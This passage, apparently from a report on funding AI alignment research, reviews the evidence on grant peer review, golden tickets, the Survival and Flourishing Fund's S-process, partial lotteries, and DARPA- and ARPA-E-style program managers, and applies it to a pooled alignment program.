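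The effect of range restriction could be large. Explaining 1 percent of the variation in Fang and colleagues' sample corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. The standard correction raises this to roughly 0.4 across all applications, but it assumes that citations fall as much per percentile point lower down as they do near the top. That cannot be true, because grants would then average fewer than zero citations well before the 50th percentile. The correlation across all applications is therefore probably below 0.4, though it could still be several times 0.09.

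Lindner and Nakamura's second objection is that the NIH's institutes intervened after proposals were scored. The institutes chose about 15 percent of their awards out of order, picking proposals they thought deserved better scores. They also negotiated changes before funding proposals, and cut budgets and durations most for those with the worst scores. A grant with a mediocre score may therefore have succeeded because of changes made after review. Lindner and Nakamura think a proper test would fund proposals at random across the whole range of scores and leave them unchanged. Both worked at the NIH center that runs the reviews, so they had an interest in defending them, but range restriction is a standard statistical problem whatever their motives.

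The best reply is that a funder needs help choosing between proposals near the cutoff, such as the 8th and 18th percentiles, rather than between the 5th and the 80th, and Fang and colleagues studied the range near the cutoff. Wang describes a direct test. When a US stimulus law briefly let the heart institute fund proposals that missed its usual cutoff, 165 grants that would normally have been rejected produced about as many citations per million dollars as 458 that had met it. The difference was too small to detect, which doesn't show that the two groups were equally good.

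A few studies also follow rejected applicants. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008), in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, tracked 668 people who applied for fellowships from the European Molecular Biology Organization. The 130 winners later published 31 percent more papers than the rejected applicants, and their papers earned 22 percent more citations. But the winners' citation lead had been 53 percent before they applied, so the committee may mostly have recognized past success. In the organization's program for young group leaders, the winners' lead grew from 41 to 49 percent. In both programs, good selection can't be separated from the help the award gave. By the measure Bornmann and colleagues used, between 26 and 48 percent of the decisions were wrong.

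Publishing allows cleaner comparisons because rejected papers usually appear elsewhere. Blogger mattsclancy's *What does peer review know?* describes data on about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals, in which papers that reviewers liked tended to be cited more. Wang found that average review scores still helped predict citations among papers rejected by a machine-learning conference. Reviewers can evidently tell better work from worse to some extent, at least once it is finished.

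### Citations and what they miss

Almost all this evidence relies on citations as a measure of success. Bornmann and colleagues defend this measure by pointing out that clinical articles that experts judged important soon after publication later drew many more citations than others.

Lindner and Nakamura think citations are a bad measure on their own. Scientists often cite papers that help them persuade readers, and they cite strong positive findings more than equally relevant weak or negative ones. Some studies with more than 1,000 citations have proved impossible to reproduce. If reviewers marked down a flashy proposal for its poor methods and the resulting work was widely cited, their good judgment would look like an error in the data.

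Reviewers and citing authors can also share tastes. If both favor a fashionable topic, scores will predict citations even when neither measures the value of the work well. This would make panels look better than they are. Range restriction has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Are panels biased against new ideas?

Wang cites a review of 105 studies, which concluded that grant peer review predicts later performance weakly at best and that its clearest documented effect is a bias against innovative work. Wang also cites evidence that the NIH penalizes researchers who change direction when they apply to renew a grant. Alignment funders have particular reason to worry about this bias, since many researchers think existing agendas leave out plausible approaches.

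The economists' study of NIH grants seems to be evidence against the view that review panels systematically prefer safe work. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse produced 22 percent fewer papers among the most cited 0.1 percent, a bigger gap than for citations overall. If panels preferred safe work, the grants they scored best should have produced fewer of these exceptional papers.

But the panel had approved all of those grants. An unusual proposal that reviewers disliked would normally have received no money, so its results would be missing from the data. The study therefore shows that panels can recognize exceptional work among proposals they already find acceptable, but they could still be biased against unusual proposals when deciding which ones are acceptable. The most cited papers are also not necessarily the most novel, since a predictable advance in a large field can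 receive many citations.

Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty, so a funder can't simply treat split scores as a sign of an original idea.

### What carries over to alignment

The findings on reviewer agreement probably apply best to alignment. They come from medicine, machine learning and many other subjects, and in the Norwegian data the differences between subjects were modest. Alignment reviewers are unlikely to agree more than reviewers elsewhere, since experts in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues were sharply divided over verifiable architectures and circuit analysis.

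The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 teams, about one application in eight. Suppose two independent panels had each drawn up that shortlist, with scores that followed a bell curve and were as reliable as those of the Norwegian funders. By a rough calculation, the two lists would share about 35 percent of their names at a reliability of 0.50 and about 46 percent at 0.65, so more than half of the shortlisted teams would have been different with other reviewers. The real overlap could be higher or lower, because short application forms give reviewers less to disagree about but also less information to judge by.

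A pooled effort could measure how much its own reviewers agree by sending a tenth of its applications to two panels that don't know of each other. With 800 applications, that would mean 80 extra sets of reviews. The program would learn how much weight its rankings deserve before it had any research results to check them against. NeurIPS repeated its two-panel experiment in 2021 with a tenth of its submissions, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the instructions to authors.

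The findings on prediction apply less well to alignment, because citations are a poor guide to whether a method will work on systems more capable than people. A popular method attracts citations while many teams work on it. Sparse autoencoders would have looked like an excellent investment by this standard in 2024, shortly before Google DeepMind's team turned to other work. An impossibility result of the kind RESI would welcome might end a line of work yet earn few citations.

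The studies also offer almost no evidence on how to choose between agendas. The NIH sorts applications by topic into about 200 committees, and each committee scores proposals against others on similar subjects. The economists compared grants from the same committee in the same year. Even if scores predicted results perfectly within each committee, they would not show whether immunology deserved more money than heart research. Similarly, a panel might rank interpretability proposals well without having any special insight into whether interpretability deserves more money than formal guarantees.

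Panel review is therefore better suited to choosing proposals within an agenda than to choosing among agendas. It can probably screen out clearly weak proposals and sometimes identify an exceptional one, but small differences in score near the funding line mean very little. If an agenda has only a few applicants, program staff will learn more from reading the reviewers' reasons than from averaging their scores.

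Reviewers could also make their judgments easier to check by estimating the chance that a method will beat a simple alternative on a named task. Unlike a score of 6 out of 7 for "innovation", an estimate of 30 percent can be compared with the result, and after enough such estimates a funder would know which reviewers to trust. Google DeepMind's mistaken prediction about sparse autoencoders was testable in the same way. A reviewer with a good record on current models might still misjudge later ones.

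## What should be done when the judges split?

An average score of 5 out of 10 can mean that three reviewers all found a proposal mediocre, or that one gave it a 9 and the other two a 3. A funder that ranks proposals by average score treats the two cases alike.

The reviewer who gave the 9 may have seen something the others missed. Wang cites evidence that evaluators mark down ideas far from their own work, and that one person's criticism carries too much weight in a group. So a good but unusual idea could easily end up with only one supporter.

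Or the 9 may be mostly chance, in which case a funder who acts on it is acting on error that averaging the scores would reduce. In the Norwegian data, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of only 0.18 to 0.29, so chance must explain many high scores.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket is a rule that lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used one since 2017 in the Villum Experiment, its program for untested ideas. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are and, according to Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*, work independently of one another. Each has one "decisive vote", which the foundation considers when it ranks the applications. Its board makes the awards and can still reject a proposal that received a decisive vote, but it must have strong arguments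 for doing so.

In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asks for money for a unit that would study how the agency funds research and test golden tickets "to make bolder bets on novel ideas". A White House report later recommended golden tickets too, and COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* describes a pilot already under way in NSF's technology directorate.

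Reviewers would have plenty of chances to use their tickets. In Swiss data that Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line. But the tickets' effect on results is unknown. The published study of Villum's program relies on interviews and surveys about how grantees see risk, and NSF's proposal came with no evaluation of outcomes.

### A test on rejected papers

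Wang looked for an answer in the records of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. The study covers 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024. It asks which of them the conference should have accepted if it had had a few more places, and compares four rules for choosing. Three invented papers with the same average show how the rules differ:

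| Scores | Panel mean | Highest score | Gap between top two | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 3 (one enthusiast) | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 7, 7, 1 (one opponent) | 5 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 5, 5, 5 (agreement) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Wang's minority support rule uses the gap between the top two scores, after removing the part that the panel mean and the number of reviewers could predict. The rule is meant to capture the signal behind a golden ticket. Variance, by contrast, measures disagreement in either direction, so it doesn't distinguish an enthusiast from an opponent.

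Wang measured success by a paper's citation percentile among all submissions from the same year, usually counting two years of citations. The benchmark was a lottery among the rejected papers. With extra places equal to 10 percent of the papers accepted each year, the rules compared with the lottery as follows:

| Rule | Gain over lottery (percentile points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
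| Highest score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Score variance | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Minority support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The panel mean beat minority support by 7.75 points, with an interval of 4.35 to 11.09. Minority support did about as well as a lottery. The panel mean did best when places were scarcest, beating the lottery by 10.7 points when there were only 1 percent more places.

This is good evidence that a lone high score adds little to the average, but weaker evidence against golden tickets. A reviewer with one ticket would probably use it on a favorite, which is closer to the highest-score rule, and that rule did almost as well as the panel mean. But its success seems to have come from papers that other reviewers also liked. When Wang adjusted for the panel mean, the highest score no longer had a clear advantage over the lottery. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same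 year, panel mean and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated bar for acceptance, and that paper did just 0.17 points better on average.

None of the reviewers in the data held a ticket, and someone who can use such a vote only once might draw on knowledge that scores don't capture. The reviewers also judged finished papers rather than research plans, and Wang could find citation records for only 69.8 percent of the rejected papers.

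For alignment, the most important limit is that Wang compared average citations, while the case for golden tickets rests on rare, very large successes. Each rule picked 686 papers at the 10 percent budget, so a few transformative ones would barely change the average. Those few matter more than the average to a pooled effort that needs at least one agenda to work, and citations might not identify them.

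### Is disagreement a good sign?

Some funders might prefer to reward disagreement in general. At ARPA-E, program directors tend to favor proposals that divide reviewers. The evidence is mixed on whether such proposals turn out better. Wang cites a 2018 study by Barnett, Glisson and Gallo that found no link between reviewers' disagreement and later citations. But the study could track citations only for the 227 funded applications out of 2,063, and a proposal with one enthusiast and several doubters would usually not have been funded. A 2024 study of ICLR papers by Xie and colleagues found that papers were cited more when their reviewers disagreed, even among rejected papers.

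In Wang's own comparison, choosing by variance beat choosing by minority support by 3 points but fell 4.7 points short of choosing by the panel mean. Wang removed the influence of the panel mean from minority support but not from variance, so the 3-point gap doesn't show that a lone opponent is a better sign than a lone supporter.

Scientists seem to like disputed projects. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) showed biomedical researchers real project abstracts with invented panel scores on a nine-point scale, and asked which projects they would fund first. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points worse for each extra unit of variance. At that rate, they would find a project whose scores had a standard deviation of 2 points as attractive as one with unanimous scores and an average 0.4 points better.

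In Carson and colleagues' first experiment, the preference for disputed projects was strongest among participants whose own field was closest to the project. If the NIH adopted these specialists' preferences, about 10 percent of its funding decisions would change when money was tight. Participants did not give bad reviews more weight than good ones, which weakens the argument that enthusiasts need a special power to overrule critics. In a second experiment, participants dropped disputed projects first when the budget was cut, but did not add many when it grew.

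The experiment measured preferences. It could not show whether disputed projects produce better results, because the scores were random and a disputed project was therefore no more promising than any other. Carson and colleagues wanted to check funded projects, but the NIH would not release individual reviewers' scores.

For individual proposals, the evidence best supports using the average score to fill a few extra places. Golden tickets are worth trying on a small scale if the funder records which proposals won only because of a ticket and later compares them with those that just missed funding on average score.

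### When experts disagree about whole agendas

Averaging works less well for agendas, because disagreement about them often has lasting causes, such as different expectations about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Asking more people does not remove these causes, and the average of two camps' views may describe a future that neither expects.

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that each of three agendas will succeed:

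| | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Expert 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Averaging puts C first, though two of the three experts prefer something else. If each expert instead controls a third of the budget and spends it on the agenda they think most likely to succeed, all three agendas get money.

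The better choice depends partly on how much money each agenda needs. Assume that each expert is equally likely to be right, that the agendas succeed or fail independently, and that a third of the budget is enough for any of them. Funding C alone gives a 25 percent chance of success. Funding all three gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.75), or 62.5 percent, if Expert 1 or Expert 2 is right, and 25 percent if Expert 3 is. The average is 50 percent, twice the chance from funding C alone. But if each agenda needs the whole budget to succeed, splitting the money guarantees failure, and funding C alone is the best choice.

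That calculation also averages over the experts, so the mistake lies in ranking agendas by their average chance and giving everything to the top one, rather than in averaging itself.

Budget shares also give experts less to gain by exaggerating. If Expert 1 claimed a 90 percent chance for A, A's average would rise to 30 percent and overtake C's. With equal shares, the claim would change nothing, because Expert 1 was already spending a third of the budget on A.

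On the other hand, an agenda that is everyone's second choice can end up with nothing. If Expert 3 left, the other two would fund A and B, and C would get no money even though both give it a one-in-four chance. Equal shares also give a poor judge as much money as a good one.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used a more flexible system of shares since 2019. It recommends grants, many of them for AI safety, to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors. The "S" in S-process stands for simulation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* and its announcement of the 2025 awards describe these steps:

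1. The funders agree on four to twelve recommenders, who read the applications.
2. Each recommender states how much good every further dollar to an applicant would do. The first dollars usually count most, and beyond some amount more money is useless.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications in a series of meetings and revise their figures.
4. The funder states in a similar way how much they value letting each recommender direct more money.
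5. Software uses all these figures to simulate how the recommenders would spend the money, and calculates a grant for each applicant.
6. The funder decides whether to follow the recommendations.

A simplified example shows why the value of each further dollar matters. A recommender has $100,000 to give. She rates the first dollar to lab P at 10 points and the first dollar to lab Q at 6, and the value of further dollars falls steadily, reaching zero at $200,000 for P and $120,000 for Q. She gives her first $80,000 to P, whose next dollar is then worth 6 points, the same as Q's first. She splits the remaining $20,000 equally, so P gets $90,000 and Q gets $10,000. If another recommender had already given P $80,000, she would split her whole budget equally and Q would get $50,000. One recommender's support for P thus lets others give more to Q, which would not happen under a simple ranking by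 votes.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve recommenders in three tracks. The fund recommended $34.33 million in total, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. It allocated $3.58 million of this, about a tenth, by averaging the twelve recommenders' figures and treating the average as a thirteenth recommender.

This gave money to applicants that many people liked moderately. FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, got $676,000 from the artificial recommender and $243,000 from the twelve people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, got $1.6 million, nearly all from the three people on one track, and nothing from the artificial recommender. That doesn't prove its average rating was low, since the others' money may already have met its needs.

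### Would it work for a pooled effort?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the 2025 results together report about $136 million in grants, not counting $9.6 million that another program organized. The S-process can therefore handle sums larger than the Alignment Project's budget. The announcements don't report what the research achieved, so readers can't judge from them whether the recommenders chose well.

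The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited about. As with golden tickets, the risk is that the excited recommender has overestimated the applicant. If twelve people judged an applicant with independent errors of the same spread, the highest estimate would exceed the truth by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Some of the grants that recommenders are most excited about will therefore be the ones they overestimate most. Discussion may correct a few of these errors, but it may also lead an enthusiast to abandon a good idea.

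A recommender who thinks a grant is harmful can publicly disown it but cannot veto it. Recommenders disowned two of the 88 grants listed in 2025, including one for $667,000. A pooled effort might need a stronger safeguard, because some alignment research could also make AI systems more capable, and a harmful project can do damage that good projects do not undo.

Continuity is another difficulty, because the fund changes its recommenders every round and warns past winners that new recommenders may see their work differently. A theory agenda that needs eight years could lose its funding because its one champion had left. Longer, staggered terms for recommenders would reduce that risk. A round also takes six to eight months, about as long as the Alignment Project's single round.

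The fourth step is the hardest to copy. Tallinn can decide how far to trust each recommender, and in 2025 the three people on the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million while the three on the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. The Alignment Project's sixteen backers would struggle to agree on such unequal shares, particularly if their own nominees got less. They could more easily agree to let experts who favor different agendas direct equal shares, with about a tenth of the money allocated by the experts' average so that a widely respected second choice still gets some funding.

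## When is it better to draw lots?

When two proposals near the funding line have almost the same score, a second panel might well reverse their order. The funder can hold another meeting to choose between them, or it can let a random draw decide.

Fang and Casadevall, two of the scientists who found that NIH scores barely predicted citations, proposed awarding grants by lottery in *Research Funding* (2016). Panels would only sort applications into those that deserve money and those that don't, and a computer would draw the winners from the first group. If the NIH could fund 10 percent of applications, the panels might admit the best 20 to 30 percent to the draw. Unsuccessful applicants could enter the next draw four months later without rewriting anything.

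Fang and Casadevall think experts can spot infeasible or badly conceived projects, but cannot rank the good ones. They call the existing system "already in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". They expect a real lottery mainly to reduce bias. When money is scarce, one hostile reviewer can block a proposal, and over time a few reviewers can steer a whole field.

### The cost of competing

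A ranking also encourages applicants to spend too much time on their proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a survey in which academics at leading US universities spent 19 percent of their available research time preparing grant proposals. In Gross and Bergstrom's economic model of the problem, each scientist has a project of some value and decides how much effort to put into the proposal. More effort improves the chance of a grant but takes time away from research.

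As awards become scarcer, scientists with good projects have to work harder on their proposals to stand out. If reviewers could judge proposals perfectly, then as the number of awards fell toward one, the value of the research lost to proposal writing would approach the value of the research funded. Scientists who also want grants for promotion or prestige work harder still, and the program can then do science more harm than good.

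A lottery reduces this waste because a strong proposal earns only a place in the draw. Suppose 100 scientists apply, 45 qualify and 15 win. Each qualifier has a one-in-three chance, so in the model each gives up a third as much research time as they would for a certain grant. Total effort is then a third of what it would be in an ordinary contest with 45 awards. Since there are also a third as many awards, the waste per award is the same as in that easier contest. However, the funded projects are of lower quality, because the 15 winners are drawn from the best 45 projects instead of being the best 15.

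In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical examples, the effort that drawing lots saves applicants outweighs the loss of quality when few can win, but they chose the numbers for illustration. They have some empirical evidence that effort depends more on competition than on paperwork. When Australia's health research council halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them.

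### Three ways to run a draw

Most discussions of lotteries assume that the funder pays for every proposal above an upper threshold, rejects every proposal below a lower one, and gives those in between an equal chance of funding.

Under this design, a small change in one score can greatly change a proposal's chance of funding. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, give an example with eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two each have a one in two chance of the other award. If one reviewer raises the fourth-best proposal's score by a point, just enough to get it into the draw, its chance rises from zero to one in three, and the chances of the other two fall to one in three. A funder that introduced the lottery because it distrusted small differences in score still depends on them at two thresholds,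 one for winning outright and one for entering the draw. Using real scores from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, Goldberg and colleagues found that a one-point change in a single review could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs.

A second approach uses the uncertainty in the scores to decide who enters the draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, describe how the Swiss foundation does this:

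1. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality, allowing for differences between reviewers, and gives a range that probably contains the true value.
2. The foundation ranks the proposals by estimate and sets a provisional funding line at the estimate of the last one it could afford.
3. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line and rejects those whose whole range is below it.
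4. It draws lots among the rest for the remaining money.

With two awards and these four invented proposals, the line would be at 7.0:

| Proposal | Estimate | Range | Chance of an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 7.5 to 9.5 | 100% |
| B | 7.0 | 6.0 to 8.0 | 50% |
| C | 6.5 | 5.5 to 7.5 | 50% |
| D | 5.0 | 4.0 to 5.9 | 0% |

Goldberg and colleagues' own method, MERIT, needs only the ranges, which could run from a proposal's lowest score to its highest. If one range is entirely above another, MERIT ranks the first proposal as better. If the ranges overlap, it treats the order as unknown. It then sets each proposal's chance of funding to give the best expected result under the least favorable order the ranges allow. If two proposals with overlapping ranges compete for one award, picking either one outright gives no chance of funding the better proposal in the worst case, while a coin toss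 guarantees a 50 percent chance. Under MERIT, a funder also never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose range is entirely above it.

The third approach, the Clipped Linear Lottery from the 2026 paper, removes the sudden jumps. The funder multiplies every quality estimate by the same number, then adds or subtracts a fixed amount so that the chances add up to the number of awards. Anything below 0 becomes 0, and anything above 1 becomes 1. Here is an example with four proposals and two awards:

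| Estimated quality | Doubled | Minus 0.6 | Chance of an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

The best proposal is guaranteed an award. A computer decides the other award by picking a random number between 0 and 1. The 0.4 proposal wins if the number is below 0.2, and the 0.7 proposal wins otherwise.

If reviewers raise the second proposal from 0.4 to 0.45, the funder has to subtract 0.65 instead of 0.6 to keep the chances adding up to two. The middle two chances become 0.25 and 0.75, each a change of five percentage points. A multiplier larger than two would make the result more like an ordinary ranking, and a smaller one would make the chances more equal.

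This method assumes that a gap of 0.3 between scores means the same thing anywhere on the scale, an assumption MERIT doesn't need. Goldberg and colleagues recommend interval methods to funders that distrust the scores, and the Clipped Linear Lottery to those that mainly want to limit the influence of any single review.

### What funders have found

New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for potentially transformative health research. Three panel members, who are not told the applicants' names, vote on whether each idea is transformative and viable. An idea that gets at least two yes votes enters the draw.

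*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 126 of the applicants. Sixty-three percent accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40 percent would accept one for other types of grant. Among earlier applicants, 78 percent of winners approved, compared with 44 percent of those the panel had rejected. Winners were also more likely to answer the survey, so the results probably overstate support. Several respondents wanted the council to fund outstanding applications outright and draw lots only among the rest.

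Three-quarters of respondents said the lottery had made no difference to the time they spent applying. This is only weak evidence against Gross and Bergstrom's model, because the lottery decided very little. From 2013 to 2019 the panels rejected 308 of 394 applications, and 56 of the remaining 86 won grants. In 2016 and 2018 every application that passed the panel got a grant. Applicants still had to persuade the panel, so they had little reason to spend less time applying.

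The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports bigger changes. Since 2022 the academy has awarded small grants in the humanities and social sciences by lot among applications that meet a quality threshold, about 60 percent of the total. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. Researchers of Asian heritage won 17 percent of awards, up from 11 percent. But their share of applications also rose, from 13 to 19 percent, so most of the increase in their share of awards came from the change in who applied. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, says that people who had ruled themselves out began to apply. That is a benefit, but it also means more people spend time on proposals that fail.

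Lotteries have done less to reduce bias in selection. NERC (2025), the British funder of environmental research, compared its funding rounds before and after it introduced a three-tier lottery. Gaps in award rates by sex, ethnicity and disability all narrowed, but by amounts that chance could explain. White applicants' lead over applicants of other ethnicities fell from about 16 percentage points to 9, but a more typical draw would have left it at about 12. Even a draw among all fundable proposals could not have reduced the gaps much, because the panel's decisions about who qualifies can also be biased. In the simulations in *Reliability, bias and randomisation in peer review*, lotteries as funders usually run them also had little effect on bias. These results cast doubt on the benefit that Fang and Casadevall valued most.

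NERC expects a lottery to save reviewers' time, because panels no longer have to carefully rank applications near the funding cutoff. The Volkswagen Foundation, which has drawn some of its grants for unconventional research by lot since 2017, also found that the draw relieved reviewers who faced many equally good proposals. The foundation reports that outside evaluators, who interviewed its grantees and examined its awards, found the method particularly suitable for groundbreaking research.

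The most detailed cost estimates come from a German foundation for innovation in higher education that draws lots before review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the foundation received 6,033 short expressions of interest in 2024, drew 500 by lot, invited full proposals and funded 152. Based on applicants' and reviewers' estimates of their hours, the process cost about €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million for a conventional review of full proposals. But the draw eliminated more than nine in ten eligible ideas before any expert had judged them. It would be a poor choice for an alignment program if only a few applicants had an idea that mattered, because it would probably eliminate all of those ideas.

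There is little evidence on how lotteries affect the research itself. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because its grants last up to two years and it needed more time to see results. In New Zealand, a follow-up of 88 shortlisted researchers over an average of 3.8 years found that winners of the draw published 5 percent fewer papers than losers and received 6 percent more citations. The margins of error were wide, and for papers the plausible range ran from a third fewer to almost 40 percent more. This comparison measures what a grant did for its recipient, not whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel. In *A year in metascience (2025)*, the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that tests ways of funding science, judged the evidence too weak to call partial lotteries highly effective.

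### Does a lottery abandon judgment?

People often complain that a lottery ignores what reviewers know. In *Metascience comes of age*, Coe argues that even a gap of 0.2 marks suggests some difference between two proposals, and asks why a gap of one mark, or ten, should matter if 0.2 doesn't.

The first part of this argument is right. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) proved that a funder who has a complete probability model and trusts it can always do at least as well without randomizing. If the funder expects one project to produce 7.0 units of value and another 6.9, choosing by coin toss produces 6.95 on average, which is less than choosing the first. Wang also found, in a study of rejected conference papers, that choosing by average score beat a lottery, so scores near the cutoff can carry some information, at least about finished papers.

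The second part is weaker, because ignoring a large gap loses much more estimated quality than ignoring a small one. In the example with four proposals, funding the top two gives a total estimated quality of 1.6. The Clipped Linear Lottery gives 1.54 on average, a loss of about 4 percent. An equal draw among all four gives 1.05, a loss of about 34 percent. A funder might accept a 4 percent loss in return for saved time or useful data, but it would need a very good reason to accept a 34 percent loss.

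Adding reviewers is often a better remedy for unreliable scores than a lottery. In a trial in which applicants reviewed one another, the UK Metascience Unit found that agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. But alignment is a small field, and a program may struggle to find nine qualified reviewers without a stake in the result.

The political objections to lotteries may be harder to overcome than the mathematical ones. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, suspects that few agencies have tried lotteries because officials and politicians find them distasteful. A minister would have to explain why a lower-scoring project got public money instead of a higher-scoring one. The Clipped Linear Lottery makes this somewhat easier to defend, since a higher score never means a lower chance of funding.

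### A way to test reviewers

A funder that supports only the top-ranked proposals never learns what the rejected ones would have achieved. A lottery reveals some of this by funding some proposals with lower scores. If those projects do as well as the ones with higher scores, the scores predicted little within that range. The funder can also find out what its money achieved by comparing winners and losers that had the same chance of an award, as in New Zealand.

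The Clipped Linear Lottery suits this purpose because the funder knows every proposal's exact chance of being funded. When analyzing the results, the funder can count each funded proposal that had a 20 percent chance as five, to represent the similar ones that lost. Proposals with no chance provide no evidence, so a funder that wants to test whether its rejections were right has to give a few of those proposals a small chance, after removing any that are dangerous or plainly infeasible.

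The funder of a small program would be slow to learn whether scores predict success. Suppose 30 percent of high-scoring projects succeed and 20 percent of low-scoring ones do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the funder would need about 290 projects in each group. If the rates were 50 and 20 percent, it would still need almost 40 in each. A fund the size of the Alignment Project, which made 60 awards, would have to combine several rounds or use outcomes that arrive quickly, such as whether a new method beats a simple one on a named task.

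### Where a lottery would help an alignment program

The Alignment Project's first stage would have suited a lottery, because the timetable gave reviewers one week for more than 800 short forms. A similar program could shortlist the best applications outright, reject the clearly weak ones, and use a Clipped Linear Lottery for those in between. A team that lost the draw would lose only the time it spent on a short form.

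There is less reason to draw lots at the second stage. By then each team has spent up to four weeks on a full proposal, and reviewers have much more information to judge it by. Since most of the shortlisted teams won awards, a lottery would also have done little to reduce the effort of competing.

The program should decide how much money each agenda will get, then hold a separate draw within each one. Fang and Casadevall hoped that lotteries would help new areas of research by removing reviewers' favoritism toward established ones. But in a single draw where every proposal has the same chance, an agenda with few applicants would still get few awards. Reviewers also need to remove harmful proposals before each draw.

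Lotteries make much less sense for choosing among a few large agendas. If each needs only part of the budget, funding several usually gives a better chance that at least one works than drawing lots for all the money. If each needs the whole budget, a draw is a harmless way to break a tie, but it does no better than picking any of the tied agendas. Luck tends to even out over 60 small grants but not with one large award, and the program would learn almost nothing about its reviewers from a single draw among six agendas.

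## Do program managers with a free hand choose better than panels?

A lottery reduces reliance on anyone's judgment. DARPA, which funds advanced research for the US military, instead relies heavily on individual judgment. It hires technical experts for a few years and lets each of them decide what to fund.

### How the DARPA model works

DARPA has about 100 program managers and a budget of about $3.5 billion, according to *DARPA's Innovation Model* (Grayson, 2020). That is roughly $35 million a year for each manager. The agency has no laboratories, so companies and universities do all the research. Every program has an end date, and so does every manager's job, usually after three to five years.

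ARPA-E copied this model for energy research. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, describe how it works there:

1. A new program director chooses a technical problem and sets measurable targets.
2. Applicants send short concept papers. Outside experts review them, and ARPA-E encourages some applicants to write full proposals.
3. Other outside experts score the full proposals, and applicants can reply to their comments.
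4. The program director recommends which proposals to fund, without having to follow the scores.
5. The head of the agency makes the formal decision and can refuse, but nearly always agrees.
6. The program director manages the projects and can change them along the way. The average project in Goldstein and Kearney's data grew from 2.2 years to 2.7, and from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

One early ARPA-E program set out to make electric-car batteries that stored at least 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. ARPA-E selected 9 of the 74 full proposals. The 9 included new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium, because ARPA-E wanted several routes to the same target. A program director, who sees all the proposals, can tell which ones would complement each other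 more easily than a reviewer who reads half a dozen.

*The DARPA Model* calls this a "portfolio policy", in which the agency funds several rival ideas, finds out which ones work, and may bring the teams together to learn from each other. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* reports that managers also introduce researchers to one another and set competing technologies against each other. A program's success may therefore owe more to what its manager did after the awards than to which projects the manager chose.

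### What ARPA-E's directors chose

ARPA-E collects scores from outside reviewers that its directors are free to ignore, so researchers can compare its choices with those a panel would have made. Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, which averaged three reviews each, and 165 projects that were over by the end of 2015. If a program had selected nine proposals, for example, they set its funding line at the ninth-highest average score.

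By that standard, a panel would have rejected 55 percent of the finished projects. If the directors had ignored scores, the figure would have been about 69 percent, the share of all full proposals that ARPA-E turned down.

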